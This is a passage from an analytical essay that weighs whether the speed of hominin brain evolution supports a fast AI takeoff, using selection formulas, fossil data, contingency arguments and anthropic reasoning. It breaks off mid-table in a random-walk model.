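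Even a useful mutation is likely to die out, because it starts in a single individual, who may die young or fail to pass it on. Let *p* be the chance that the mutation survives this early period. If the number of copies each carrier passes on follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + *s*, the mutation dies out only if every copy passed on also dies out, so 1 − *p* = *e*^(−(1+*s*)*p*). For small *s*, *p* is approximately 2*s*.

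The second formula describes a mutation that does spread. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. It has to rise from about one carrier per *N* non-carriers to about *N* carriers per non-carrier, an increase by a factor of *N*². That takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

If a mutation gives an advantage of 3 percent, which is large for a single mutation, its chance of spreading is 2 × 0.03, or 6 percent. In a population of 100,000, the natural logarithm of which is 11.51, spreading takes 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768 generations. Population size makes little difference to this time, which rises to only 875 generations with 500,000 individuals.

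Yudkowsky puts the time since the split from chimpanzees at a few hundred thousand generations. At an assumed 25 years per generation, the six million years since the split contain 240,000 generations, and the last 2.5 million years, when nearly all the brain growth occurred, contain 100,000. The next table shows how many mutations could have spread through a population of 100,000 if each started as soon as the last had finished.

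| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | In sequence since the split | In sequence in the last 2.5 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 6% | 768 | 312 | 130 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,303 | 104 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,026 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 230,259 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers limit what Yudkowsky calls serial depth, the number of changes that can build on one another. They do not limit the total amount of change, because many mutations can spread at the same time. Suppose mutation B gives an advantage of 5 percent, but only to individuals who also carry mutation A. While 1 percent of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent, so in practice B can spread only once A is common.

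The table also allows for too much change, because it leaves out the wait for each mutation to appear. Yudkowsky estimates that a particular change to one letter of DNA turns up about once every 100 generations in a population of a million, which would mean once every 1,000 generations in a population of 100,000. With a 6 percent chance of spreading each time, it would have to appear about 17 times, over some 17,000 generations, before it spread. Only about 14 such steps would fit in sequence since the split. If any of a hundred different mutations would do at each stage, the wait falls to about 170 generations, and more than 250 steps would fit. Either way, there was too little time for an intricate organ to evolve from scratch. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's observation that a human brain looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex.

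He draws two conclusions from the formulas. First, natural selection is slow and clumsy, so the improvements it produced in a few hundred thousand generations can't have been very hard to find. Second, the improvements must have stayed valuable. If the advantage of a typical mutation fell to a tenth of its former size, each one would be a tenth as likely to spread and would take ten times as long. Evolution would nearly stop, but hominin brains kept changing.

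### Markers chosen after the fact

Yudkowsky compares two intervals in the fossil record to argue that progress didn't get harder. He uses 3.2 million years for the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million for the one from *H. erectus* to us. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, he argues, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

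Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that these are just names palaeontologists have given to certain fossils, and there is no reason to think they mark equal steps in ability. If ten times as much improvement happened in the first interval, progress did slow down sharply. He replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain size all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress, though he admits that this is hand-waving.

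Fossil brain volumes provide a rough check. Hominin brains were still around 450 ml about 2.5 million years ago. *Homo ergaster*, the early African relative of *H. erectus*, averaged 825 ml about 1.75 million years ago, taking the middle of its range, and late Ice Age humans averaged 1,499 ml around 30,000 years ago. The brain grew by a factor of 1.8 in about 750,000 years, then by another factor of 1.8 over the next 1.7 million. Growth slowed by more than half in percentage terms, and from about 500 to about 390 ml per million years in absolute terms.

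A chart of brain size that begins with the earliest hominins curves upward mainly because brain size hardly changed for the first few million years. If the chart begins 2.5 million years ago, the acceleration disappears. These averages are crude, and Püschel and colleagues, who tracked change within species, found faster growth in later species. But the data show no sign of anything like a tenfold slowdown, so Yudkowsky's reply holds up reasonably well for brain size. It is harder to judge whether it holds for ability, because nobody knows how much cleverer a typical *H. ergaster* was than an australopith.

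### If selection on brains intensified

A more serious objection is that six million years may be the wrong measure of how much selection human intelligence required. Once hominins lived by tools, planning and alliances, differences in intelligence would have increasingly affected who survived and had children. If selection for intelligence became a thousand times stronger after *H. erectus* appeared, the 1.8 million years since then would contain about as much selection for intelligence as all of earlier animal evolution.

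Yudkowsky accepts that selection on hominin brains almost certainly intensified, perhaps by a lot. A species can undergo only so much total selection, because only so many individuals can fail to reproduce, but selection can shift from one trait to another. He also cites a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since the start of farming, though he thinks much of that change involved things like digesting milk and wheat.

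His main reply is that stronger selection doesn't allow for sharply diminishing returns. It could explain faster progress even if improvements were getting no easier to find. But however strong selection on brains is overall, a mutation spreads only if it gives its carriers a real advantage. If better wiring had been getting much less valuable, the formulas imply that little more of it would have evolved. He adds that anyone who expects geneticists to find signs of enormous selection on hominin brains should also expect humans to be enormously more intelligent than chimpanzees.

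This reply has a gap, because the formulas describe numbers of offspring and the argument is about ability. Yudkowsky acknowledges one case where a mutation's reproductive advantage greatly overstates its effect on the mind. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny difference in intelligence can make a large difference in the number of offspring. He thinks we should lower our estimate of the returns to the extent that this happened.

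The same problem seems to arise in any social rivalry where success means outdoing others. Each new mutation could have added less to ability than the one before and still spread just as quickly. If social competition drove much of the brain's growth, this exception covers much of the record.

The concession about selection also weakens the most striking part of the argument, the speed of hominin evolution. If selection became a hundred times stronger, six million years of hominin evolution contained as much selection as 600 million years at the earlier strength. A large gain from that much selection would not be surprising. That leaves the more modest claim that ability kept rising roughly in proportion to selection. Testing this claim would require measuring both, and Yudkowsky offers no measurement of either.

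### From hominins to AI takeoff

To apply this to AI, Yudkowsky has to connect what was hard for evolution with what is hard for engineers. He argues that engineering should generally be easier, because people can plan several parts together and test a design in their heads. For example, evolution has invented a rotating wheel only a few times, because half-finished versions are of little use, while engineers build wheels routinely.

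He then imagines that people need 80 years to build an AI with the mind of a *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if it took another 90 years to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce *Homo sapiens*. Humans and chimpanzees have most of their brain structures in common, so he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake and argues that engineers who could build the earlier mind should be able to add the rest.

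This doesn't necessarily follow, because engineering could be easier than evolution at every stage and the hardest stages could still be different. Yudkowsky grants the possibility but thinks it unlikely without a specific reason to expect it. However, engineers may not build anything like a *Homo erectus* along the way. He himself mentions that chess programs overtook people without acquiring the rest of an ape's abilities. If AI abilities arrive in a different order, we can infer little about the time between two stages of AI from the relative lengths of two stages of hominin evolution.

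Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects the comparison more broadly. Evolution changes the genes that set up a brain, and each brain then learns almost from scratch. A lifetime may contain billions of learning steps for every step of evolution, and most of what the brain learns is lost at death. Developers don't train AI systems this way, so Pope considers human evolution a very bad basis for predicting how AI abilities will grow. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* (2021) is more cautious. It judges that many comparisons between evolution and AI may be quite weak, including those used to argue against a fast takeoff.

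Suppose, though, that the comparison holds and returns stay roughly proportional all the way up to the human level. A fast takeoff still doesn't follow. Steady work on a problem with proportional returns produces steady progress, and five million years of steady progress is nothing like an explosion. The premise that carries the inference to fast takeoff is that an AI can use its gains to improve itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond and using it to buy more bonds. If *y* is ability and *m* is a constant, the two cases are

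$$y = mt \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = my$$

Ability grows linearly in the first case and exponentially in the second. Yudkowsky thinks a real AI would either stall because its improvements were too small to lead to further ones, or take off very fast. In his view, a gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

Simple models don't support this, because they allow a wide range of outcomes between a stall and an explosion. Suppose ability is the square root of all the work done so far, and the speed of work equals ability. Ability then rises in a straight line indefinitely. If ability is proportional to the work done, it grows exponentially. If it is the square of the work, it becomes infinite in a finite time, at least in the model. Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting sudden changes, such as an AI gaining access to thousands of times more computing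 power in a few minutes, but they don't come from the hominin record.

Even exponential growth can be slow. As a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out, *m* can have any value. At 2 percent a year, ability doubles every 35 years, while at 2 percent an hour, it doubles every day and a half. We cannot estimate *m* for an AI from fossils, because hominins never redesigned their own brains and natural selection did not become more effective as they became more intelligent.

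Fossils also don't show what lies above the human level, and for that Yudkowsky relies partly on psychology. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests to him that the human brain is far from the best possible design. He also sees no reason why improvement should suddenly become harder just beyond the point evolution happened to reach. Both arguments would be about as good if humans had taken sixty million years to evolve from apes instead of six.

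## The view that special conditions produced human intelligence

The chimp-to-human argument starts with a lineage whose brains were already growing, so it doesn't show how often lineages reach that stage. Several leading twentieth-century evolutionary biologists thought they almost never do. If hominins met a rare combination of conditions, the speed of their evolution is much stronger evidence about those conditions than about the evolution of intelligence in general.

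### One outcome among very many

The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson made this case in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964) against scientists who hoped to find intelligent life elsewhere. He multiplied four probabilities. He considered suitable planets fairly likely and life on them less so. He rated the chance that this life would evolve in a predictable way as exceedingly small, and the chance that it would lead to humanoids as almost negligible. Humans came from a chain of events more than three billion years long, and Simpson thought a different chain would not have produced our species.

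That is almost certainly true of our species, but Simpson needed it to be true of intelligence. He defined a humanoid as any organism with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its body, but his argument concerned the chance of duplicating humans. When a pack of cards is shuffled, the chance of any particular order is about 1 in 10^68, yet about 22 percent of shuffles leave at least two aces side by side. The history that led to us is like one particular order. Intelligence might be more like the neighbouring aces if enough other histories would also have produced it, but Simpson had no estimate of how many would.

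In his debate with Sagan, Mayr counted lineages instead of steps. Bacteria and similar cells were the only life on Earth for about two billion years and branched into 50 to 100 lineages, none of which became intelligent. Of the 60 to 80 major groups of animals that came later, only the one that includes vertebrates produced high intelligence, and there it arose in just one of about 24 orders of mammals. But Mayr's tally counts the same success again at every level. A tally for the elephant's trunk would look much the same, because the trunk also arose in just one order of mammals.

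Mayr's comparison with other traits is better evidence. Eyes have evolved scores of times and high intelligence only once, so he thought that high intelligence either isn't favoured by selection or is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Sagan replied that if we can generalise from one planet, we should conclude that planets like ours produce a technological species with time to spare, and if we can't, we shouldn't generalise from Mayr's count of failures either. This isn't quite fair, because the many lineages on Earth are a larger sample than one planet.

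### The tape and the wall

Stephen Jay Gould made two arguments that people often confuse. In one, about accidents, he imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it from an early point. He expected a radically different result, because small early differences would change which groups survived. Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, in *Convergent minds*, illustrate this with *Pikaia*, a small animal whose survival was improbable and which they describe as the ancestor of all modern vertebrates. Without it, there might have been no fish, and therefore no mammals.

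Powell and colleagues note that Gould was mainly concerned with body plans. He argued that the ones we see are a small fraction of those that would have worked equally well. If so, an animal with our anatomy is unlikely to evolve again. But an animal doesn't need a backbone to have a complex brain, as octopuses show. To reach a conclusion about intelligence, Gould would also have to show that few of the alternative bodies could have supported it.

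Gould also argued, in his 1996 book *Full House*, that the rise in complexity is a passive trend that began near the simplest possible living thing. Most organisms are still bacteria. He compared the process to a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Because the wall blocks one side, the drunk always ends up in the gutter. Simpson had held a similar view. According to *Life In The Universe*, a NASA volume, he concluded in 1949 that the only universal trend in evolution is "a tendency for life to expand".

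The wall is a good reason to doubt a general push toward intelligence, but it doesn't make intelligence improbable. The drunk does reach the gutter, and Mussini uses the same kind of process to argue that humans will probably not be the last technological species. But a random walk implies slow progress at the top. The typical distance it covers grows with the square root of time, so going ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long. The tripling of hominin brain size in 2.5 million years doesn't look much like that. Anyone who accepts Gould's account of life as a whole therefore needs to explain why something pushed hominins.

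### What a bigger brain costs

Selection probably works against bigger brains in many lineages, and the most obvious reason is how much energy brains use. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, puts the upkeep of a kilogram of brain at 313 megajoules a year, compared with 30 for a kilogram of most other tissue. At those rates, a 1.3 kg brain in a 51 kg woman makes up 2.5 percent of her weight but uses about 21 percent of the energy her body needs for upkeep.

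An animal also can't cut its brain's energy use when food runs short. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that the body keeps supplying the brain during starvation, and that interrupting this supply generally does lasting damage to the brain's development. So a lineage must be able to feed its brains through the worst season, even if food is plentiful in an average year.

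Large brains also take time to grow. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that female guppies bred for larger brains grew more slowly in their first ten weeks than those bred for smaller brains. A delay matters more when the young are more likely to die. Suppose a species takes eight years to mature instead of three. If 80 percent of the young survive each year, the share that live long enough to breed falls from 51 percent to 17 percent. If 95 percent survive each year, it falls only from 86 percent to 66 percent. This may partly explain why birds with relatively large brains tend to live longer, as *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports.

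Birth is a further problem in humans because a newborn's head barely fits through the mother's pelvis. Much of the brain's growth has to happen after birth, which leaves the infant helpless for a long time.

Even a brain that needs little energy may not be worth having, because learning takes time. The biologist Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, compares two kinds of bee. The cactus bee feeds from a single species of cactus and hatches knowing what the flower looks like and how to handle it. A bumble bee can use almost any flower, but a young one may spend a long time learning what a flower is.

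In an invented example of this trade-off, a specialist bee collects 10 units of food each day its flower is open. A learner collects nothing for five days, then 10 units a day from whatever is open. Its larger brain uses 1 unit every day. The specialist's flower is open every day in a stable habitat and on half the days in a changing one.

| | Stable habitat | Changing habitat |
| --- | --- | --- |
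| Specialist, lives 20 days | 200 | 100 |
| Learner, lives 20 days | 130 | 130 |
| Specialist, lives 8 days | 80 | 40 |
| Learner, lives 8 days | 22 | 22 |

The learner does better only in the changing habitat, and only if it survives for more than 12.5 days. Change can also be too fast. If unfamiliar flowers replaced the old ones every five days, the learner would starve. Dornhaus cites research in which learning fails to evolve when the best strategy changes too quickly within a lifetime or the available cues are too unreliable.

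*A larger brain confers a benefit* reports that larger brains helped male guppies learn to find mates. The researchers conclude that costs and benefits balance at a different brain size in each species, depending largely on its ecology. If they are right, most lineages should settle at a modest brain size, and a lineage whose brains keep growing needs a special explanation.

### What may have changed for hominins

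Biologists have proposed many such explanations. Mayr favoured a hypothesis from the palaeontologist Steven Stanley, in which hominins had to give up climbing trees completely before their brains could grow, because mothers needed their arms free to carry helpless babies whose brains were still growing. Walking upright also frees the hands for making tools. But hominins walked upright long before their brains grew much, so upright walking was at most one of several conditions. Stanley's hypothesis fits the dates better, because a hominin could walk upright and still spend part of its life in trees.

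Better food would have made a large brain easier to support. Meat is rich in energy, and cooking makes food easier to digest, which may have allowed hominins to spend less energy on their guts. If the extra energy caused the brain to grow, Yudkowsky can't infer from that growth that brain wiring kept improving. However, cooking may have started too late to explain the first near-doubling of the brain. Dornhaus puts the first use of fire at two to three million years ago, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, cite work that places the control of fire mainly in the Middle Pleistocene, which began less than 800,000 years ago.

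A variable climate could have favoured hominins that learned quickly, for the same reason that the changing habitat favours the learner bee. Dornhaus objects that many other large mammals live on the African savannah, and none evolved anything like human intelligence. Group living is another popular explanation, since it might reward individuals who can coordinate with others or outwit rival groups. However, group size poorly predicts cognitive ability in carnivores, birds and insects. Key argues that diet and ecology are important influences on primate brain size but can't by themselves explain why hominins are such extreme outliers.

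These explanations also differ in whether they can account for continued growth. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, distinguish thresholds, which are problems of fixed size, from gradients, which grow as a lineage responds to them. Running long distances is a threshold, because once a lineage has adapted to it, there is no reason to keep changing. Competition among clever individuals is a gradient, because as they become cleverer, so do their rivals. Sustained change in one direction is rare in fossils. One analysis of 251 sequences of measurements from 53 lineages found that a directional trend was the best description in only 5 percent of cases, and more sensitive methods raise this to 13 percent. Ben‐Dor and Barkai think hominins are unusual in that their trend lasted for about two million years. They count social competition, variable climate and sexual selection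 among the possible gradients, and cooking as closer to a threshold.

Dornhaus favours sexual selection as the explanation, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates. Peacocks' tails and deer's antlers can become extravagant this way even if they make survival harder. If hominins happened to choose mates for their intelligence, this would explain why intelligence grew so fast, why it did so in only one lineage, and why it brought no obvious increase in early human populations.

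It would also make human intelligence a complete accident. But choosy mates are common, so her objection about the savannah applies here too. She answers that the chosen trait is essentially arbitrary, which makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Elsewhere in the essay she says that a scientific explanation of human intelligence has to predict how intelligent other species should be, and an arbitrary choice predicts almost nothing about that.

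Defenders of this view can accept most of these objections, because they don't need any single condition to be rare. Suppose five conditions are necessary and each holds in one lineage in ten. If the conditions are independent, one lineage in 100,000 meets all five. But they are probably not independent. Free hands make tools more useful, tools give access to better food, and better food makes it easier to raise slow-growing children. If one lineage in ten meets the first condition and each of the others then has an even chance of following, one lineage in 160 meets all five. The strength of the case depends heavily on how closely the conditions are linked, which nobody has measured.

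Proponents of this view also risk choosing the conditions to fit the outcome. *Evolving a Field* observes that accounts of the growth of the human brain have tended to be after-the-fact stories about adaptation. Hominins had hundreds of unusual features, so it is easy to pick a few and call them necessary.

### Modelling the drivers

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) calculates how large a brain different ecological and social challenges would produce. In the model, a female divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which she uses to get more energy. She faces four types of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner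 against another pair. Natural selection then adjusts how her body grows to maximise her number of offspring.

How often she succeeds depends on skill. In the version that produces human-sized brains, the chance is

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{e^{0.6x}}{e^{0.6x} + d}$$

where *x* is skill, which the model measures in terabytes, and *d* is the difficulty of the challenge. Against nature, *d* is fixed at 1.15. Against a rival, *d* depends on the rival's skill. If she works with a partner, *x* becomes the geometric mean of their skills, the square root of one multiplied by the other. These are some results:

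| Challenge | Her skill | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone against nature | 4 | 91% |
| Alone against nature | 2 | 74% |
| With a partner of skill 4 against nature | 2 | 83% |
| Against an equally skilled rival | any | 50% |

The table helps to explain the model's most surprising results. Halving a lone forager's skill lowers her success rate by about 16 percentage points, but by only 8 if she has a skilled partner, so cooperation favours smaller brains. When two rivals both invest in larger brains, they succeed exactly as often as before and have less energy to spare. Such arms races start in the model but often collapse, with females putting their energy into early reproduction instead.

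González-Forero and Gardner then searched for the mix of challenges whose results best matched living people. It was about 60 percent ecological, 30 percent cooperative and 10 percent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals, and it produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg. For Neanderthals, the best match was 80 percent ecological and 20 percent cooperative.

These percentages are shares of the challenges that individuals face, not shares of the increase in brain size, although The Scientist's *What made human brains so big* attributes about 60 percent of that increase to environmental challenges. Cooperative challenges, which make up 30 percent of the total, make the brain smaller than it would otherwise be.

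The result also depends on how they set up the model. It has 13 parameters with empirical estimates, such as the energy cost of tissue, and nine more for which they chose reasonable values that made the model match human growth when individuals faced only ecological challenges. With these values, ecological challenges alone already produce a brain the size of a Neanderthal's, so it is not very surprising that adding social challenges doesn't help. Tuning the model to social challenges instead might give a different answer. David Geary of the University of Missouri called their conclusion about social pressures "likely premature" and questioned whether the model captures how difficult it is to live in groups.

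Every animal faces ecological challenges, so their large share in the model doesn't explain why only hominins grew such large brains. In the model, human-sized brains evolve only if extra skill keeps bringing fairly steady benefits, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that this happens when the young can learn from knowledge their group has accumulated. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, a separate model by Muthukrishna and colleagues also produces a self-reinforcing, human-like takeoff only within a narrow range of conditions. Both models support a version of contingency in which this growth rarely starts but continues easily once it does.

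González-Forero later extended the 2018 model to follow evolution step by step, and found that the outcome depends on ancestry. Under identical conditions, one ancestral genotype led to a human-sized brain and another led to no brain at all. The outcome seems to depend on whether the ancestor could already grow a large body while facing social challenges. This is a rare calculation about brains that supports Gould's thesis about replaying the tape, although only in a model.

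The 2024 paper is better known for concluding that selection didn't directly favour larger brains. Instead, brains grew as a by-product of selection for ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. In simplified form,

$$\text{change in brain size} \propto \sum_{\text{ages}} (\text{genetic link between brain and follicles}) \times (\text{selection on follicles})$$

If the genetic link between brain size and the number of follicles is zero at every age, brain size doesn't change. The link becomes positive when life is challenging and learning remains useful, so mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life.

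This result is weaker evidence that intelligence was an accident than it sounds, because it follows largely from the model's definitions. Fertility depends only on follicles and survival is constant, so only follicles can be under direct selection. But a larger brain still helps a female obtain the energy that she turns into offspring. When González-Forero includes these indirect effects, selection does favour larger brains at the start.

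The model's match with fossils is mixed. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles find that the path to *Homo sapiens* fits fairly well, taking about 2.8 million years if each step lasts 11,500 years. But the model's Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and its *Homo habilis* alternates between brains of about 400 and 1,000 ml. Skill also rises much less than brain size. Neanderthals end up with a brain 45 percent larger than that of *Homo erectus* but only 7 percent more skill, mainly because the model gives them memories that take more energy to maintain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that nobody has yet compared this model with rivals, so it shows only how the human brain could have evolved.

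### Does "once" mean "improbable"?

Much of the case for contingency rests on the fact that human-level intelligence evolved only once. According to an article in The Conversation, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex and complex animals also arose only once, and each depended on earlier steps. The familiar examples of convergent evolution, such as eyes and wings, nearly all come from one group of complex animals. If seven such steps each had a 10 percent chance, intelligence would evolve on one suitable planet in 10 million. At 1 percent each, it would evolve on one in 100 trillion.

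The percentages are only illustrations, however, and at 50 percent each the answer would be one in 128. The evidence is that each event appears to be unique, but whether that makes it improbable depends on what happens after the first success. Dornhaus notes that if every species had its own chance, the record suggests odds of roughly one in 10 million. If the first intelligent species prevents any other from evolving, there was only one chance, which succeeded.

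A calculation shows how much this matters. Let λ be the number of technological species we would expect by now if they arose independently and never interfered with one another. Given that at least one has arisen, the chance of finding exactly one is

$$P(\text{exactly one} \mid \text{at least one}) = \frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda} - 1}$$

This chance is 99.5 percent if λ is 0.01, 58 percent if λ is 1, and 3 percent if λ is 5. Without interference, finding only one species is therefore good evidence against a high rate. But if the first species always prevents a second, the chance is 100 percent for every value of λ, so finding only one is no evidence about the rate. The time the first one took to evolve is still informative.

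Humans could plausibly prevent a second species from evolving human-level intelligence, since we already occupy most of the land and use much of its food. Sagan pointed out that European invaders destroyed Aztec civilization, so we can't infer from its lack of radio telescopes that the Aztecs would never have built any. The same reasoning applies to the origin of life, because existing microbes would probably eat or outcompete any new life that arose. But pre-emption by humans can't explain why no dinosaur or early mammal evolved human-level intelligence before we existed.

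Extinction can also make a repeated event look unique. Suppose a trait evolved ten separate times, and each lineage had a 10 percent chance of surviving to the present. If at least one survived, there is a 59 percent chance that only one did, and biologists who studied only living species would then conclude that the trait evolved once.

This is a good reason to be cautious about ancient steps such as the complex cell, since a microbe that died out two billion years ago may have left no trace. It applies less to civilization, because an earlier industrial species would probably have left signs in the rocks, such as emptied ore deposits. A lineage that reached the level of early *Homo* and then died out would be much easier to miss.

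## How anthropic selection could explain the observed pace

If the first technological species on a planet prevents any later ones from arising, anyone who counts the technological species there will find exactly one, their own. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) worked out how much this weakens arguments from human evolution. Carl Shulman was then a researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky works, and Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on observation selection effects.

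Shulman and Bostrom were responding to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, who had reasoned that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. This argument works only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, so Shulman and Bostrom compare two cases. In Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to ours, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence develops on only 1 in 10^1000 planets that have life.

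In both cases, every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so a civilization can't work out which case it is in from that finding alone.

The selection effect can reconcile Hard Intelligence with our existence only if the universe has so many planets that somebody would exist somewhere despite the low odds on each. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) estimates that the observable universe probably has no more than 10^24 planets. If those were the only planets, Hard Intelligence would imply a chance of about 1 in 10^976 that anyone existed anywhere, and our existence would be overwhelming evidence against it. Some cosmological theories describe an infinite universe, which would have enough planets.

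### God's Coin Toss

What we can infer from our existence then depends on which rule we use to reason about it. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main rules with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You know how the experiment works, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. What is the chance that the coin landed heads?

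Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which here could be everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, a random person is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, while after tails the chance is 10 in 1,000. Learning that you are in one of those ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

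The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers are in your situation. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) gives the rule as a reweighting, where *N* is the number of observers on a hypothesis and *P* is its probability before you take your existence into account:

$$P_{\text{SIA}} \propto N \times P$$

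Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because a thousand people would be in your situation after tails and only ten after heads. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads and tails become equally likely, because ten people would have your evidence either way.

| | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
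| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

### What the rules imply about evolution

If the reference class is all intelligent beings that evolved, your existence is no evidence under SSA about whether planets where intelligence evolves are common or one in 10^1000. Every member of the class comes from such a planet in either case, so you should keep the odds you gave the two cases before considering your existence.

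Some of the evolutionary record is still useful evidence under SSA. In a talk titled *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. Observers could exist on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. If you were undecided between sonar existing on 1 percent and on 100 percent of planets with observers, finding it here should make you favour the higher figure by 100 to 1. Traits that evolved outside our own ancestry, such as the intelligence of octopuses, are therefore important evidence for anyone who accepts SSA.

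Critics of SSA object that its answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If crows count as observers, then under Hard Intelligence a random observer would almost never be a person, because nearly all crow-like creatures live on planets without people. Finding that you are a person would then favour easy evolution about as strongly as SIA does. SSA itself provides no reason to exclude crows, although excluding them seems natural.

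SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 20 trillion humans will ever live. By the reasoning of God's Coin Toss, learning that you are among the first 200 billion should make you favour the smaller total by 100 to 1. Many people find this absurd, and some adopt SIA because it cancels the effect.

SIA strongly favours easy evolution. If you started out thinking Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely, you would end up thinking Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely, because there would be 10^1000 times as many observers in our position if it were true. Even if biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to one against it.

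One argument for SIA uses a radio show that tosses a coin, calls one random number from the telephone directory on heads and calls a hundred on tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Another argument involves betting. Suppose that everyone in God's Coin Toss, before learning their room number, accepts a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $50 on heads. Together they win $1,000 on tails and lose $500 on heads, so as a group they do well by following SIA.

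Neither argument is conclusive. The phone's owner exists whether or not it rings, but people do not exist before they are created. The bets favour SIA only if we add up everyone's winnings. If we instead take the average person's result in each toss, it is a $1 gain half the time and a $50 loss the other half. Ćirković examined several arguments for SIA in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* and judged them flawed or at best inconclusive.

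SIA also has strange consequences. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that it exists. If computer simulations of people could be conscious, advanced civilizations might run enormous numbers of them with experiences like ours, and SIA can turn a small suspicion that we are simulated into near-certainty. Shulman and Bostrom also note that people may object to drawing strong conclusions about biology from almost no biological evidence.

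Even SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, and we see an old planet and no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually appeared early, or often spread through whole galaxies, fewer observers would see what we see. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as 1 planet in 10^1000.

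### From arrival to speed

So far, the selection effect explains only why we find that intelligence evolved, but the chimp-to-human argument relies on how quickly it evolved. A species whose ancestors took 300 million years to get from an ape's abilities to ours could also study its past, and it would find that its intelligence had evolved slowly. The selection effect therefore explains the fast pace we observe only if intelligence evolves quickly in most histories that produce observers.

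That is possible, because selection can affect the timing of events as well as whether they occur. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, argues that life needn't be easy to start just because it appeared early on Earth. Planets with observers are not a random sample, and on those planets even a very unlikely step may have happened early. An anthropic explanation of the speed of human evolution could take at least three forms:

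- **The lucky climb.** Nothing pushed our ancestors toward greater intelligence, but they had a run of luck.
- **The favoured lineage.** Unusual conditions made selection push our ancestors hard toward greater intelligence, while most other lineages had no such push.
- **The late accident.** A single, extremely improbable event occurred in our recent ancestry, and ordinary selection did the rest quickly.

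People who say "the anthropic principle explains it" often don't specify which of these explanations they mean, but the explanations make different predictions and have different implications for AI.

### Testing the lucky climb

A random walk is a simple model of the lucky climb in brain size. Suppose a lineage starts with a 450 ml brain and each level up makes the brain 19 percent larger, so seven levels up it is about 1,500 ml. At each step the lineage goes up or down one level with equal chance. It produces observers if it gets seven levels above its start before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

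The fastest possible climb is seven rises in a row, with a chance of (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. Whether observers should expect to see such a climb depends on how many slower ones also succeed. The number of paths that first reach level 7 on step *n* gives

$$P(\text{first arrival at step } n) = \frac{7}{n}\binom{n}{(n+7)/2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

for *n* = 7, 9, 11 and so on. Adding these up to various deadlines gives the following results:

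| Deadline | Walks that arrive in time | Share of those that arrive in seven steps | Median arrival |
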